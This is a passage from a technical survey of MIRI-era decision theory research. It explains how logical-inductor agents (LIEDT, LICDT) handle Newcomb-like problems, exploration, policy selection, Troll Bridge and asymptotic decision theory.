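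Chris Leong (2018), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, doubted that this answer covers Drescher's version, in which the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. If one agent one-boxes after a short calculation and another does so after a very long one, only the first would find the box full. Someone who had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT replied to Leong that Drescher's puzzle fits none of them.

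Another defense of the PA agent is that it is right to two-box because it has no proof that ZFC is consistent. An inconsistent ZFC would prove every statement, including false ones about the agent, so the agent has no guarantee that a ZFC predictor would recognize a one-boxer.

This defense requires more certainty than the payoffs justify. In the running example, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the forecast is more than 55% likely to match the act, and few mathematicians would put the probability that ZFC is consistent that low. A proof-based agent cannot use this confidence because it considers only what it can prove. The agent's reasoning also remains odd. PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing and does not prove that it pays $10, although any agent that the predictor could recognize as a one-boxer would get $10.

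A different objection is that a much stronger agent could always falsify the forecast by running the predictor and doing the opposite, so no predictor could be reliable against it. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov calls this a diagonal step, after the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In that proof, a program can defeat a supposed universal predictor by running forever if the predictor forecasts that it will halt, and halting otherwise.

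The objection shows that a weak predictor cannot be accurate about every strong agent. But an agent has no reason to defy the forecast here. A sound predictor cannot prove whether an agent that defies the forecast will one-box or two-box. Under the 2015 rules, the predictor then leaves the box empty, so the agent one-boxes and gets nothing. A strong agent that ignored what it could calculate and one-boxed after a few simple steps would get $10. Nesov's post covers both situations in which agents want to be predictable and situations in which they don't. Later work on committing to a policy early builds on the same idea.

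Several people who replied to Leong thought that fairness mattered less than whether such situations arise. One said that Drescher's puzzle simplifies a bargaining problem, which Soares and Fallenstein also describe. A person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person completely. The person knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to a 9.

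The person gets $9 because the agent can predict them and will adapt. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. Leong answered that dealing with other agents is sometimes just like this, and suspected that any procedure that did well on such problems would do worse on others. The reply was that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faced and then use the procedure suited to it. Leong came to accept this for some problems. In Drescher's puzzle, an agent that did this would still have to settle on one-boxing in a way that the weaker predictor could follow.

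## 2017: a predictor that shares the agent's beliefs

An agent that acts on what it finds likely but cannot prove needs probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own program's output. Standard probability theory does not provide them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in standard logic every statement implies any true statement. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated any digits of π. An agent that met this standard and knew its own program would be certain of its next act, and a predictor that had read the program would never be wrong.

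Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed the logical inductor to assign reasonable probabilities to logical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. People at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, soon began to discuss simple agents that use it to make decisions. In 2017 Garrabrant and Abram Demski each worked out how such an agent fares against a predictor that uses the same inductor, so that the prediction is the agent's own belief about what it will do. The agent learns to two-box against this predictor, and the proof is short.

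### Probabilities as market prices

On each day n, a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. At a probability of 0.5, anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that read the day's prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

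Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a sequence exists by giving an algorithm that computes it. The algorithm simulates more and more traders, merges them into a single trader and searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Most of the inductor's other properties follow by contradiction. If the prices had a lasting fault that an efficient program could detect, some trader would get rich from it.

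Newcomb's problem mainly involves two of these properties, one of which is introspection. If the price of a sentence on day n lies within some interval, and not too close to its ends, the inductor assigns this fact a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

The other concerns sentences about their own price. Take the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were 90 cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader could sell shares for 90 cents that never pay out. If the price were 50 cents, the sentence would be true, and a trader could buy shares for 50 cents that pay out $1. Neither mistake can go on forever, so the price converges to 80 cents. The rules require traders to respond smoothly to prices, so they can't switch suddenly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents. As a result, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which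 side it is on, and the sentence appears to them to have an 80% chance of being true.

A program can use this as a substitute for a coin. The first example in Garrabrant's 2020 talk *What Would I Do* is a program that outputs "left" if its inductor gives that output a probability below 50%, and "right" otherwise. If the program leaned toward "left" for long, the inductor's probability for "left" would rise to 50% or more, and the program would switch to "right". The program is deterministic, but in the long run the inductor can do no better than to treat its output as a fair coin toss.

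### Why the agent has to explore

The agent needs this kind of coin because it can otherwise hold a false belief forever. Garrabrant demonstrated this in April 2017, in the forum post that described the equal-power predictor. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it takes whichever has the higher expected utility conditional on taking it. The $10 is worth 1 unit of utility and the $5 is worth half a unit. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly that taking the $5 would be worth about 0.5, but falsely that taking the $10 would be worth about 0. The agent reads the resulting prices and takes the $5, so the market cancels the second bet, which was conditional on taking the $10. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day.

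Not every logical inductor has such a trader. In the discussion of the post, someone defended the example by arguing that inductors' dynamics are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. David Manheim compared the trap to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that does not cross the street even when no cars are coming. The robot has never crossed a street, so it doesn't know whether it would get hurt.

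The remedy is exploration. Demski's version uses a sentence S that is true exactly when its own price is below ε, and the agent explores whenever S is true. The price of S converges to ε for the same reason that the price in the earlier example converges to 80 cents. When the agent explores, it takes the act it considers least likely, given that it is exploring. If there are two acts, the agent takes each in at least a fraction ε/2 of the rounds in the long run. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any act whose probability has fallen below ε, without using a separate sentence.

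No efficient predictor can predict these rounds. Suppose a fast program could pick out days on which S was more likely than ε to be true. A trader could run the program, buy shares in S for about ε on those days and profit without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The same argument applies to every easily computed subset of days, such as the even-numbered ones. However, the rounds need not resemble independent coin tosses. *What Would I Do* includes a comment that such an agent might choose "left" many times in a row and still be unpredictable. A predictor with more computing power than the inductor can predict the rounds, because it can calculate the day's price precisely enough to tell whether it is just below ε or just above.

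Exploration also fails if ε shrinks toward zero at an easily computed rate, because some easily computed set of days is then so sparse that the values of ε on those days have a finite sum. On those days, a rich trader can again bet that the neglected act is worthless, and a second trader can hold the probability of that act just above ε so that exploration never starts. The second trader's total loss is bounded because the sum is finite. An agent can explore on a vanishing share of all days, but only if it still explores infinitely often on every easily computed subset of them.

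Proof-based agents can use the chicken rule, under which an agent that can prove which act it will take must take a different one. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it never finds such a proof, so the rule works without ever being triggered. An agent with a logical inductor, however, has to actually explore in a share ε of its rounds. Garrabrant noted that this could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, but he thought another consequence was more serious. The agent can now take the same act either by preference or by exploration, and a predictor may be able to foresee the act in one case but not the other.

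### LIEDT and LICDT

The two agents that Demski compared in October 2017 both explore in this way. They differ in how they choose the rest of the time:

LIEDT takes the act a with the highest E(U | A = a).

LICDT takes the act a with the highest E(U | A = a and S).

Here A is the agent's act, U is its utility, and the logical inductor supplies the expectations. LIEDT and LICDT are logical-inductor versions of evidential and causal decision theory. LIEDT judges an act by how well things go when it takes that act for any reason, while LICDT considers only the cases where it takes the act as an experiment. These experiments are meant to work like a randomized trial. If people who choose a drug differ from people who don't, comparing the two groups is misleading, so researchers assign the drug at random. An agent that judges acts only by its random trials should likewise ignore any correlation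 that comes from its reasons for acting, including the correlation that makes EDT one-box.

The agents differ less in practice than in definition. If an agent has settled on two-boxing, it one-boxes only when it explores, so both definitions give one-boxing the same value. The values can differ only for the act the agent usually takes, and only if that act has a different payoff when the agent is exploring.

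Demski described the pair as punching bags, useful mainly for comparison with better theories, and thought that an alternative by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was probably a better baseline. Benson-Tilsen expected that alternative to have false beliefs about untaken acts too. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list among the inductor's drawbacks that it wastes resources and is not a decision-making algorithm. They leave open whether it has good beliefs about what would follow if false statements were true.

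### The two-boxing theorem

Let P be the probability that the inductor gives today to the agent's one-boxing, and let I be 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. Demski's version of Newcomb's problem has the utility

U = 10P − I.

This is the running example with $1 subtracted from every outcome, because one-boxing there is worth 10P dollars and two-boxing is worth 10P + 1 dollars. The subtraction cannot change which act is better. One can think of the agent as already owning the small prize and paying $1 whenever it one-boxes.

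LIEDT comes to two-box in every round in which it doesn't explore. The proof has three steps.

1. Exploration keeps the probability of each act from falling to zero. The expectations conditional on the two acts are therefore always defined, and the agent keeps testing both.

2. By introspection, the inductor becomes almost certain of the value of P. Conditioning on a rare act can magnify the remaining doubt, but only by a limited factor. An act with probability 0.01, for example, can magnify it at most a hundredfold, and the doubt itself shrinks to nothing. In the limit, P therefore has the same value whether the agent supposes that it will one-box or that it will two-box.

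3. The expected utility of one-boxing approaches 10P − 1, and that of two-boxing approaches 10P. Two-boxing is ahead by 1 whatever P is. Once both estimates are accurate to within less than half a unit, the agent prefers two-boxing every time.

Demski's own proof leaves out the factor of 10, which makes no difference because P cancels. The argument also works for LICDT, even though its estimates are also conditional on S, because the inductor can estimate P just as accurately in exploration rounds as in others.

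Suppose that ε = 0.02, so that the agent explores each act in 1% of rounds. The table compares the agent in the theorem with one that one-boxes except when it explores:

| Usual act | P | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | 0.01 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One-boxing | 0.99 | 8.90 | 9.90 | 8.91 |

An agent that starts in the bottom row, where it usually one-boxes, will not stay there. About once every hundred rounds it two-boxes as an experiment and gets 9.90 instead of 8.90. Traders who have noticed this push up the expected utility of two-boxing until the agent usually two-boxes. The inductor then learns this new habit, P falls to 0.01, and the agent's average payoff drops by 8.82 a round. Its experiments never lead it back to one-boxing, because one-boxing now yields −0.90 and two-boxing yields 0.10.

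The highest payoff in a single round is 10, which the agent would get by two-boxing when the inductor was certain it would one-box. But the agent cannot reliably fool a logical inductor this way, so Demski says the agent has an incentive to one-box. LIEDT never acts on this incentive because it compares the two acts only at the current value of P.

The agent does badly here because its beliefs are accurate. The trick with the $5 and the $10 should also work in the agent's favor. If LIEDT did not explore, a rich trader could bet every day that two-boxing would yield nothing. An agent that was already one-boxing would continue, P would approach 1, and the agent would get about 9 in every round because of a false belief it never tested. This outcome isn't guaranteed, since a different set of traders could lead the agent to two-box from the start. But because it is possible, the theorem depends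 on exploration as well as on the predictor's equal power.

Garrabrant had reached the same result in April with a variant of the $5 and $10 problem, in which

U = (A + 100P₅)/1000.

A is the amount the agent takes, 5 or 10, and P₅ is the inductor's probability that it will take the 5. The agent gains a little by taking the 10 and much more if the predictor expects it to take the 5. Taking the 5 corresponds to one-boxing. Leaving out the division by 1,000, an agent that takes the 10 but explores the 5 1% of the time averages 10.95, while one that takes the 5 and explores the 10 equally often averages 104.05. The agent still converges to taking the 10, because P₅ is the same whichever act it explores.

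Garrabrant described the same decline in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The agent may begin by cooperating, but it occasionally defects at random. These defections are unrelated to the opponent's forecast, so the agent does better when it defects and learns to defect more. The opponent learns to expect this and defects more too. The two players' behavior is closely linked over many rounds, but in any given round the agent regards the opponent's move as independent of its own.

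### A predictor with an advantage

If the predictor knows the act itself, P in Demski's formula becomes I, and the utility is

U = 10I − I = 9I.

One-boxing now yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0, even in exploration rounds, because the predictor also predicts the agent's experiments. LIEDT one-boxes, as expected of an evidential agent. LICDT also one-boxes, although a causal decision theorist would two-box however accurate the predictor was.

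LICDT one-boxes because the predictor can foresee its random trials. A randomized drug trial works only if nothing that happened beforehand is connected with who gets the drug. Here the forecast is made before the agent acts and still matches every experimental act, so an agent that learns about cause and effect only by experiment has to conclude that its act controls the contents of the box. Demski proposed this as a general principle, the "law of logical causality", under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act.

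Demski summed up the results by saying that both agents one-box against a perfect predictor and two-box against a fallible one, but "fallible" is too broad. Suppose the predictor knows the act in a share s of rounds, exploration rounds included, and uses P in the others, and the agent cannot tell which rounds are which. One-boxing is then worth 10[s + (1 − s)P] − 1, and two-boxing is worth 10(1 − s)P. The difference is 10s − 1, so both agents one-box when s is above 0.1. With Nozick's prizes, s would only have to exceed 0.001. These agents could therefore learn to one-box against a predictor that is quite often wrong, provided that it sometimes predicts acts that the inductor cannot.

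### Full boxes that never come

A learning agent can still do badly against a perfect predictor if it sees the prediction before choosing. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see what they contain. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. In the running example, one-boxing when the large box is full earns $10, so an agent that reliably did this would do well.

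Demski considered an agent that explores by the rule "if you're too sure of what you do, do something else". Suppose that this agent saw a full box infinitely often. The predictor is never wrong, so the agent would one-box every time it saw one. The inductor's probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box would therefore approach 1. Once it passed 1 − ε, the rule would make the agent two-box on seeing a full box. But the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty, which is a contradiction. So the agent sees a full box only a finite number of times.

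In each round after the last full box, the predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw a full box. The agent would be too sure that it was going to one-box, so the exploration rule would make it two-box, and the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent stays overconfident because it never sees another full box to learn from. It therefore loses the large prize in every later round, even though the exploration rule never triggers in front of a real full box.

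According to Demski, other ways of exploring do only a little better. Part of the problem remains whichever exploration rule the agent uses. If the predictor is perfect, the agent never two-boxes when the box is full, so no amount of exploration can give it experience of doing so.

The same rule has a strange effect in XOR blackmail, a problem that decision theorists usually use as an objection to EDT. Disaster strikes in 1% of rounds, and the agent loses 2 units of utility when it does. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter to ask for 1 unit if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Paying doesn't prevent the disaster. An agent that always refuses loses an average of 0.02 units a round, while one that always pays loses 1.01 because it gets a letter in every round without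 a disaster.

CDT should refuse to pay, but LICDT learns to pay. Whenever it receives a letter, it loses 1 if it pays as an experiment, because there has been no disaster, and 2 if it refuses, because there has been one. Like the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, the blackmailer has foreseen the experiments, so LICDT mistakes the correlation between refusing and disaster for an effect of refusing.

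Demski later realized that an agent with the "too sure" rule can end up refusing if disasters are much rarer than exploration. If the agent paid in at least a fraction ε of rounds, nearly every letter would come in a round in which it paid. It would become more than 1 − ε sure of paying, and the rule would make it refuse. So the agent mostly refuses and receives few letters. This is the right result, but the agent reaches it because it is so confident that it will pay.

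### Demski's explanation

Demski read LIEDT and LICDT as genuine versions of EDT and CDT, not failed attempts at them. On this reading, they give unexpected answers because a logical inductor's self-knowledge makes them meet Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. An agent that knows P can compare 10P − 1 with 10P only at that value of P, so it never compares 10P − 1 at a high P with 10P at a low one. The inductor also supplies all the self-knowledge that Eells's tickle defense required, because the equal-power predictor uses only P.

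This casts doubt on the usual view that EDT plainly one-boxes. Demski objects that people who hold this view often give the evidential agent a different problem than they give the causal agent. A causal agent gets a diagram of what physically influences what. If an evidential agent gets the same diagram, it is unclear why its act should be evidence about the forecast. The predictor relied on past observations, which the agent may also know. The agent might even know its own source code, but it could not predict its act by running that code, because the calculation would include itself and never end. EDT is supposed to act on a logical correlation between two calculations. Whether the agent sees this correlation depends on how it handles logical uncertainty, and an agent with a logical inductor does not see it when the predictor has the same inductor.

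In such cases the agent knows the state of its deliberation, but it may not know what it will do. In Demski's example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a friend who is exactly as clever, modeled by giving both players the same inductor. If the agent leaned toward rock, the friend would expect rock, and the agent would then lean toward something else. It ends up balanced between the three moves, with an accurate probability for each. These probabilities screen off its act from the friend's forecast, although neither player knows what the agent will do.

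The general claim, that self-knowledge and learning by experiment together make EDT and CDT agree, is still mostly a conjecture. Demski proved it only for problems where utility depends only on the act and no two acts have the same utility, which excludes Newcomb's problem. Demski conjectured that the two agents can also settle on the same policies when utility depends both on the act and, continuously, on the inductor's probabilities for the acts, given a suitable choice of inductor for each agent. The two-boxing theorem does not need this conjecture, since its proof covers each agent separately. But the theorem describes only behavior in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no useful bounds on how long a logical inductor takes to approach that limit.

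The conjectured agreement also requires an environment that treats experiments and ordinary choices alike. Both agents try to ensure this by making their experiments unpredictable to anything no more powerful than their own inductor. The equal-power predictor meets the requirement exactly because it cannot foresee the experiments.

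## 2017 to 2018: attempts to repair exploration

An agent that experiments unpredictably learns what happens when nobody expects its act. In Newcomb's problem, however, the large prize goes to agents that the predictor expects to one-box, so the agent needs to learn what happens when others can anticipate its act. Demski drew this conclusion in the forum post *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017) and looked for ways to let an agent experiment predictably.

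### Exploring on a known schedule

The simplest repair is to explore at times that everyone can foresee. For example, an agent might one-box on every hundredth day and two-box on all others. An equal-power predictor knows this schedule and fills the opaque box only on the hundredth days, so one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1. One-boxing therefore comes out $9 ahead, whereas two-boxing came out $1 ahead when the exploration was unpredictable.

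The agent may be unable to use this evidence. Its own inductor also has the schedule, so on day 101 it assigns a probability near 1 to two-boxing. The estimated value of one-boxing that day is conditional on the agent one-boxing, which will almost certainly not happen, so a rich trader can again protect a false belief, this time that one-boxing is worthless on every day outside the schedule. The $10 from day 100 does not refute this belief, because day 100 is on the schedule. Unpredictable experiments prevented this problem because no trader could tell the experimental days from the rest.

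A known schedule also fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As in the running example, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $11 and the other player gets nothing. An opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate does best to defect. The agent therefore gets nothing on days when it is scheduled to cooperate and $1 on days when it defects, so it learns to defect. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, rewards foreseeable one-boxing, but only because it follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the outcome.

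Scheduled acts also cannot teach an agent when to be unpredictable. In Death in Damascus, the man does best to choose his city by tossing a coin that Death cannot foresee. If he followed a schedule of definite cities, he would only learn that Death turns up in each. One reply to Demski's post suggested separating the choice of policy from the acts it produces. An agent can predictably choose a policy whose acts are easy or hard to predict, whichever gives the better result.

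### NicerBot

Demski's own answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma was to have the agent explore policies instead of acts. The set of all functions from an inductor's beliefs to acts is far too large to search, so Demski considered only policies that depend on a few important beliefs. In a game where both players move at once, a policy can be a rule that sets the probability of the agent's move based on its estimate of the other player's move.

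NicerBot is a policy of this kind. If it estimates that the other player will cooperate with probability q, it cooperates with probability q + ε. When its estimate is right, and as long as q + ε is at most 1, the other player earns on average

10(q + ε) + (1 − q) = 1 + 10ε + 9q.

This rises by 9 for each unit of q, exactly as an agent's payoff rises with its probability of one-boxing against a noiseless policy-reader. NicerBot is in effect such a predictor for its opponent. Two players that copied each other exactly could stay at 30% cooperation forever, but the added ε makes two NicerBots push each other upward until both cooperate. Against a player who always defects, an ε of 0.05 lowers NicerBot's average only slightly, from $1 a round to $0.95.

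If the agent explored predictably into being NicerBot, a suitable opponent would see this and cooperate. The agent would find that NicerBot does well and start using it outside its experiments. But *Predictable Exploration* lists two kinds of opponent against which this fails. LIEDT and LICDT, the two learners that come to two-box against an equal-power predictor, also defect against NicerBot, because they compare acts and ignore the effect of their own tendencies. A more sophisticated opponent might defect on purpose, to teach the agent that NicerBot does badly and that only a much more generous policy does well.

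NicerBot is also not quite a best reply to itself. With ε = 0.05, a player who cooperates 95% of the time already gets full cooperation from NicerBot and earns $10.05, five cents more than a player who always cooperates. Demski thought two learners might stay near mutual cooperation without settling on it.

Exploring over policies doesn't solve the problem with the schedule, though. If the agent's inductor can predict which policy the agent will use, its estimates for all other policies can again be manipulated.

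### A bit that the predictor does not know

A separate difficulty concerns when the agent chooses its policy. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (April 2017) had described it as the second obstacle. In Garrabrant's example, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent and can foresee the agent's experiments, but the agent knows one bit, b, that the predictor does not. The predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each value of b.

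The example translates into boxes as follows. If b = 0, the opaque box is always empty. If b = 1, it contains $10 provided that the predictor thinks the agent would have one-boxed if b had been 0. The transparent box contains $1 as usual. The agent has four policies that involve no randomizing:

| If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $0 | $11 | $5.50 |
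| One-box | One-box | $0 | $10 | $5.00 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1 | $1 | $1.00 |
| Two-box | One-box | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |

An agent that learns b before it evaluates its acts ends up always two-boxing. When b is 0, one-boxing costs it $1 and gains it nothing. When b is 1, the contents of the box depend on what it would have done if b were 0, which it can no longer influence. Experiments don't help, even though the predictor foresees every one of them. If the agent one-boxes as an experiment when b is 0, any reward for its willingness to do so comes only in the case where b is 1, and the agent never sees it.

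Garrabrant thought the problem looked contrived but was common. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, despite some social penalty, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have one. Poker players constantly face the same problem. The problem also makes the agent unstable, because before it learns b, it can foresee that it will two-box whatever b is, and would prefer to bind itself to one-boxing when b is 0.

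Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the whole policy from the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before learning anything. That works for ordinary uncertainty, but a logical inductor doesn't revise its beliefs by the usual rule for updating a prior, so there are no well-defined earlier beliefs for the agent to return to. Garrabrant mentions an earlier attempt using a related construction, the universal inductor. According to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, that attempt confused uncertainty about which logical theory is true with uncertainty about the results of computations.

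### Letting an early stage choose

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, used the inductor's own history as a substitute for a prior. Let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as log n, and let m = f(n). On day n the agent first runs its inductor only as far as stage m. It then picks the policy π with the highest value of

E(U | policy = π),

calculated with the beliefs of stage m, except when it explores and picks a policy at random. Finally it runs the inductor on to stage n and gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, which returns an act. The early stage decides how to use knowledge that it does not yet have.

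This removes the dilemma about predictability. The experiments are unpredictable to stage m, so no trader at that stage can protect a false belief about an untried policy. But anyone who runs the inductor further can foresee them, so each experiment shows what happens when others expect the policy. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because on a long list of poorly tested policies, the one with the highest estimate is probably overrated.

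The method solves a version of "agent simulates predictor", the problem in which an agent loses the large prize because it can work out the forecast. Suppose it is day 1,000,000 and f is the logarithm to base 2, so the agent chooses its policy using stage 20 of its inductor. The agent can run its inductor to stage 1,000,000, but the predictor can run it only to stage 1,000. An agent that chose its act at stage 1,000,000 would two-box and find the opaque box empty, as in the original puzzle.

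With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, when it cannot yet work out what the inductor will forecast at stage 1,000 and so does not know whether the box is full. But it can learn that the forecast agrees with the policy, so that constant one-boxing brings $10 and constant two-boxing $1. It therefore chooses constant one-boxing. The predictor has run the inductor well past stage 20, so it can work out this choice, and it fills the box. By stage 1,000,000 the agent can see that the box is full, but it still follows the policy, takes one box and gets $10.

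If the predictor fills the box only when it is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the early stage can do slightly better with a policy that one-boxes just over 95% of the time, which earns almost $10.05. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, always one-boxing is best.

The predictor therefore needs more computing power than the stage that chooses the policy, but not more than the whole agent. If the predictor could run only to stage 20 itself, it would fail to predict the agent's experiments with policies, and two-boxing would again do better.

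Agents that act on proofs can't easily copy this. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that tries to stop its proof search while the predictor can still follow it. The agent must stop early enough to prove that the predictor could foresee its act, but late enough to have proved that the predictor makes no false forecasts. According to the comment, the agent can probably never do both, because of limits on what a system can prove about its own proofs with a short proof. A logical inductor doesn't need to prove that the predictor makes no false forecasts, because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger reasoner.

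Policy selection handles the hidden bit in the same way if b is the result of a calculation too long for stage m. An agent using policy selection also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because it compares whole policies and refusing loses less on average. The agent can still make full use of what the later stage finds out about, say, a digit of π, if the early stage selects a policy that does so.

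### The troll under the bridge

Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent can stay, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses as an experiment, making crossing worth 0. An agent that initially expects crossing to be worth less than staying will cross only as an experiment, so the troll will blow up the bridge each time and confirm the agent's expectation.

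Demski sketches a proof about an agent that starts out favoring crossing. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worth 0. It would then choose to stay and would cross only when exploring, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would indeed be worth 0. The agent has therefore shown that if "crossing is worth 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any system of the usual kind that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is worth 0 and stays, though it could have crossed safely. A slower-growing f only delays this result, since any f that keeps growing will eventually reach the proof.

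In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works and suggested checking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski expected the proof to ruin such a trader immediately but agreed that this needed a more thorough check.

*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post of April 2018, calls Troll Bridge unfair because it punishes randomized trials, which learners need to discover cause and effect. The post still opposes forced exploration, because an agent that never stops trying every available act will eventually try irreversible ones, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own source code. It recommends that agents experiment only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by experimenting. Demski took the same position in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), but warned that experiments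 alone cannot settle which Newcomb-like hypothesis is true, because the payoffs depend on which acts the agent tends to take.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) was an attempt to avoid forced exploration. It treats the decision problem as a function, called an embedder, that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017), Demski describes ADT as two algorithms. The first is given an embedder, inserts each strategy on a list into it, and imitates the one with the highest payoff. The second finds the embedder by keeping those that return the right payoff when the agent itself is inserted, then selecting the one with the highest predicted payoff.

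In Newcomb's problem, an embedder that inserts the strategy into both the agent's act and the forecast returns $10 for "always one-box" and $1 for "always two-box". The agent expects to get what a constant one-boxer would have got, so it one-boxes even if it has enough computing power to know the forecast.

But more than one embedder gives the right payoff for the agent's own strategy and so passes the test. Another such embedder leaves the forecast as it is for the real agent and changes only the act. If P is the forecast probability of one-boxing and the box pays 10P dollars on average, this embedder assigns two-boxing a payoff of 10P + 1 dollars, which is more than $10 whenever P is above 0.9. An agent with both embedders would two-box when P was above 0.9 and one-box when it was below. It would end up one-boxing about 90% of the time, for an average of $9.10. That is far better than $1,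 but it is not the constant one-boxing for which ADT was known.

Demski found a more damaging ambiguity in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One embedder that passes the test, the "spoofer", represents the other driver as responding to whatever strategy the agent inserts. Under this embedder, if the agent always drives straight, the other driver will learn to swerve. It is the most optimistic embedder on the list, so the agent trusts it and drives straight. If the other driver also uses ADT, it does the same, and they crash. Researchers were still arguing in 2018 about whether the crash would persist. The answer seems to depend on whether the theory allows embedders that treat two agents differently even when they always act alike.

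At first Demski suspected that the success and the failure both came from the agent's belief that it can get another agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. A more realistic agent would see that two-boxing pays more in the current round, and so would lose the large prize. Demski then decided that the test for embedders was at fault and should insert the strategy finally chosen instead of the ADT agent itself, but thought that this change might turn ADT into something like LIEDT.

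ADT was supposed to do at least as well as any strategy on its list in fair problems, where only the agent's acts affect the payoff, but the proof contained an error. Suppose a player wins $1 for making the same move as an opponent whose probability of moving left always equals the player's. "Always left" and "always right" both earn $1 a round, so ADT's rule for choosing between strategies mixes them half and half, and the mixture earns an average of only $0.50.

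A harder case is a problem that meets the definition of fairness but still singles out one decision theory. An agent may take either a plain box or a shiny one worth $10. A predictor works out which box an ADT agent would take and puts $1,000 in the other. The problem counts as fair because any two agents that take the same box get the same payoff. In one later version of ADT, the agent always finds that the box it did not take would have paid more. It takes the shiny box 50.5% of the time and earns about $5 on average, while an agent that always takes the plain box averages $505. In a 2021 post, Demski notes that the theory had to assume Newcomb-like problems don't occur to get its results.

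Demski presented policy selection as a way to keep the advantages of ADT. The forecast is still unknown at the early stage, so the agent can treat it as depending on the policy, and nobody has to supply an embedder. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* says in its discussion of counterfactuals that each level of computing power gives a different functional form of the same problem, and that none of them is the correct one.

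### How early the choice should be

Demski nevertheless called policy selection a "dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. The agent has to choose its policy after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before the inductor learns the facts that the agent would do better to disregard. A slower-growing f solves more problems in the long run, but the agent has to wait longer for sensible beliefs. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent doesn't use stage 100 of the inductor to choose a policy until about day 10³⁰.

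Richard Ngo later asked why the agent shouldn't add an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage will choose. Martín Soto, who had tried such chains in joint work with Demski, replied that each extra stage protects better against unwelcome knowledge but gives power to a less sensible chooser. Soto thinks no general method can avoid this trade-off, because a stage is too early when it has not yet learned enough. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto suspects that updateless agents do worse on average in complex environments, because they get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

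An early chooser may also fail to think of a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), study this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first but can foresee the policy of the other player, Alice. A crash costs Alice 10, and swerving while the predictor drives straight costs her 1. If Alice's policy is always to drive straight, an ordinary predictor swerves and she loses nothing. But a "crazy" predictor drives straight whatever she does. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, always driving straight costs her 10c on average and swerving costs 1, so she should swerve if c is above 0.1.

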